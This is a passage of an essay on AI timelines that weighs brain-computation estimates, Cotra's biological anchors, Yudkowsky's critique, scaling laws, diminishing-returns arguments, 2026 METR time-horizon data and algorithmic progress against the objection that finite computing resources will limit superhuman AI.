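- **Energy.** A brain runs on about 20 watts. By Landauer's limit, that is enough to erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second at body temperature, so the brain probably does no more operations than that.

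Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough, and sees a chance of under 10 per cent that a machine needs more than 10^21. Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low figures.

A single Nvidia GB300 performs about 2.5×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Even the improbable 10^21 would take only 400,000 of them. They would cost about $17 billion, less than half the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. By Carlsmith's estimates, then, the hardware to run a mind already exists, and no future limit on growth can change that. (These are peak speeds, and a real machine also needs enough memory and fast enough connections.)

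Hardware that can run a mind also needs the right software. Developers now produce such software by training, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

### Training a mind

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated the training requirement in a 2020 draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which here means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI has published a summary. Cotra asked how much computing "trained" the human brain and gave six answers, which she called anchors:

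- The **lifetime** anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to the age of 32.
- The **evolution** anchor counts what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, on the assumption that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode worm.
- Three **neural network** anchors assume a network that does as much computing per second as a brain, and estimate how much data it must learn from. The answer depends on the horizon, which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The short horizon is up to 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years.
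- The **genome** anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The table gives Cotra's central estimate for each anchor, assuming the training methods of 2020, and the weight she gave that anchor. The remaining 10 per cent allows for the possibility that all six are too low. The last two columns start from GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, which took about 10^23 operations to train. Each uses a different rate of growth.

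| Anchor | Operations | Weight | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than these because she did not expect fast growth to last. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold, and that spending on a training run would never exceed 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Her forecast thus took the finite-resources objection into account, and it still gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

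The forecast now looks too slow. In 2022, Cotra moved the date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to the growth of effective computing, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but a 2025 review by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, put the real figure at 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but better methods were tripling efficiency each year, and she had expected them to add 30 per cent. She had said she spent the least time on this part of the model.

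With the corrected growth rates, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because many people in the field now expect a similar date. That is weak support, since one forecast cannot confirm another. The lifetime anchor already looks too low, because effective computing passed it around 2025 and no model has yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's.

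### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that all such anchors are worthless. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI becomes possible once computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy too differently from brains for the comparison to mean anything. According to Yudkowsky, machines and brains use computation just as differently, and comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

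Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of superhuman AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but no one had built strong AI.

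This is a good argument against treating R as a constant that can be derived from the brain, but it is less convincing against Cotra's use of the brain as a rough scale. Researchers have measured how neural networks improve with more computing, whereas nobody has ever made a program more intelligent by supplying its computer with more electricity. The choice of anchor also matters less than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's result.

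Yudkowsky's objection does not support the critics of the forecast either. He is confident that a mind can run on less computing than a brain uses, partly because a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. Knowledge of how to build AI only accumulates, so the computing required falls every year. A fixed limit on computing is less of an obstacle if that requirement keeps falling.

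### What more computing buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the returns to computing for language models. They tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and found that it follows a scaling law:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing used in training, divided sensibly between a larger model and more text. Doubling the computing lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent, and ten times as much lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. The returns are therefore reliable but small, and a developer who wants steady progress on this measure has to keep multiplying the computing.

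The computer scientist Ed Felten had found something similar in chess. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. Hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years.

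Felten's target was the intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = a × log I,

where a is a constant. Intelligence then grows roughly as t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this plausible for machine design, though he says nobody can be sure.

The chess record is much weaker evidence against superhuman AI itself. Linear improvement still eventually passes any fixed level of skill, and a chess program beat the world champion in 1997.

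Thorstad likewise expects intelligence to grow more slowly than the effort that goes into it, because researchers in any field make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that the remaining problems are themselves harder, so machines that took over the research would face the same difficulty. He allows that this may not matter much for a small advance on present knowledge. It matters for gains of many orders of magnitude, because a small loss of productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement. His argument, like Felten's, is therefore stronger against a runaway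 explosion than against AI that merely outperforms the best people.

### Progress in 2026

AI systems have recently improved much faster than chips. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

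A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. The computing that a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.5-fold a year, so it doubles in 20 months, during which the time horizon grows about 50-fold.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70 per cent with the standard one. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew by only about a third in those eight months.

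Even specialists have underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure is closer to her first guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it does not show the revision was wrong.

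Cotra also doubts that the measure works for very long tasks. A month of programming usually breaks down into smaller jobs that different people can do, so an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

Critics object that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of METR's original tasks automatically, that none involves other people or agents, and that the times humans took to complete them came from a small and unrepresentative sample. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be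 off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem, because developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and superhuman AI would have to do both tasks well.

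### How the yardstick changes the answer

Whether intelligence keeps pace with computing depends heavily on how one measures intelligence. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

In an invented example, a model's time horizon doubles repeatedly, and its odds of completing a task equal the horizon divided by the task's length. The last column converts the odds for an eight-hour task to the difference in Elo points that would give a chess player the same odds of winning.

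| Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks | Elo points relative to the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | −361 |
| 2 hours | 20% | −241 |
| 4 hours | 33% | −120 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 67% | 120 |
| 32 hours | 80% | 241 |
| 64 hours | 89% | 361 |

The same progress is exponential in the first column, an S-curve in the second and a straight line in the third. Felten's straight line therefore comes partly from the Elo scale, on which each additional 120 points doubles the odds of winning. A critic could use the same games to plot the odds of beating a fixed opponent and get exponential growth.

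Real data show the same ambiguity. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months.

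But at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50, the same curves give horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling in about a year and a half. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, though *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at nine for Google. It calculates that benchmark trends overstate the 80 per cent horizon on real research work more than 30-fold. An employer may care about the 50 per cent horizon if it can check and discard failed attempts, but will otherwise care about the 80 per cent one.

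The loss in predicting text gives yet another picture. In November OpenAI published this figure for its models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Models became far more useful in those three years, mostly because developers trained them further after the initial training and taught them to reason at length. Anyone who judged progress by the scaling law alone would have seen a standstill. (Models that divide text into different units are hard to compare on this measure, so the flat stretch may be partly an artefact.)

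The forecast only requires knowing whether AI exceeds the best people at a given kind of work, which a ranking can show without a general scale of intelligence. But claims about an intelligence explosion or diminishing returns require a scale with equal steps, and neither side has one.

### Better algorithms

Much of the progress that chips do not explain comes from better training methods, which Epoch AI estimates triple training efficiency each year. Cotra's main source in 2020 had found a slower pace, with the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halving every 16 months, a 44-fold gain in seven years. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower still, but later research found faster gains on hard tasks, which have more room for improvement.

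A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible isolates the effect, because the hardware and the target stay the same. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by mid-2026. That is at least a fourfold gain each year. The gain may not carry over to the largest models, because volunteers tuned one small model for a single goal.

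The contest also shows how much of this work AI can do. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain takes a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that fail, and costs about $2,500. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, starting from a highly optimised version. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, so at that stage they were not clearly cheaper than people.

If better methods cut the computing needed for superhuman AI to a third every year, the projected dates come much earlier. The table repeats the calculation from the start of the section with this yearly reduction included.

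| Requirement compared with 2026, at 2026 methods | Computing doubles every year | Every three years | Every year, stopping after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 1,000 times | 2030 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 1 million times | 2034 | 2036 | 2035 |
| 1 trillion times | 2041 | 2047 | 2048 |

Once better methods are counted, a halt to Moore's Law after five doublings delays the million-fold case by less than two years rather than ruling it out. To refute the forecast, a critic would have to show that methods will stop improving too, and neither the size of atoms nor the supply of energy sets an obvious limit on that improvement.

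The table assumes that methods keep improving after computing stops growing, which may be wrong. Researchers test new methods by training models, and some methods may help only at a larger scale. Thorstad's argument about easy discoveries also applies to new methods. If methods stopped improving when computing stopped growing, the original table would apply again.

### Where the growth comes from

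Fast progress weakens the objection but also undermines the original argument for the forecast. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the growth in how much computing a dollar buys. Measured in doublings, that trend accounts for only about a sixth of the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computing. Better methods account for nearly half, and higher spending and longer training runs account for the rest. Anyone relying on Moore's Law alone would have expected much slower progress in AI since 2020.

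The objection from finite resources applies most directly to spending and the length of training runs, neither of which can keep growing at its recent pace for many more years. If both stopped growing now while chips and methods kept improving at their present rates, effective computing would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. In 2020, Cotra assumed growth of only 3.6-fold a year, including the effect of rising spending.
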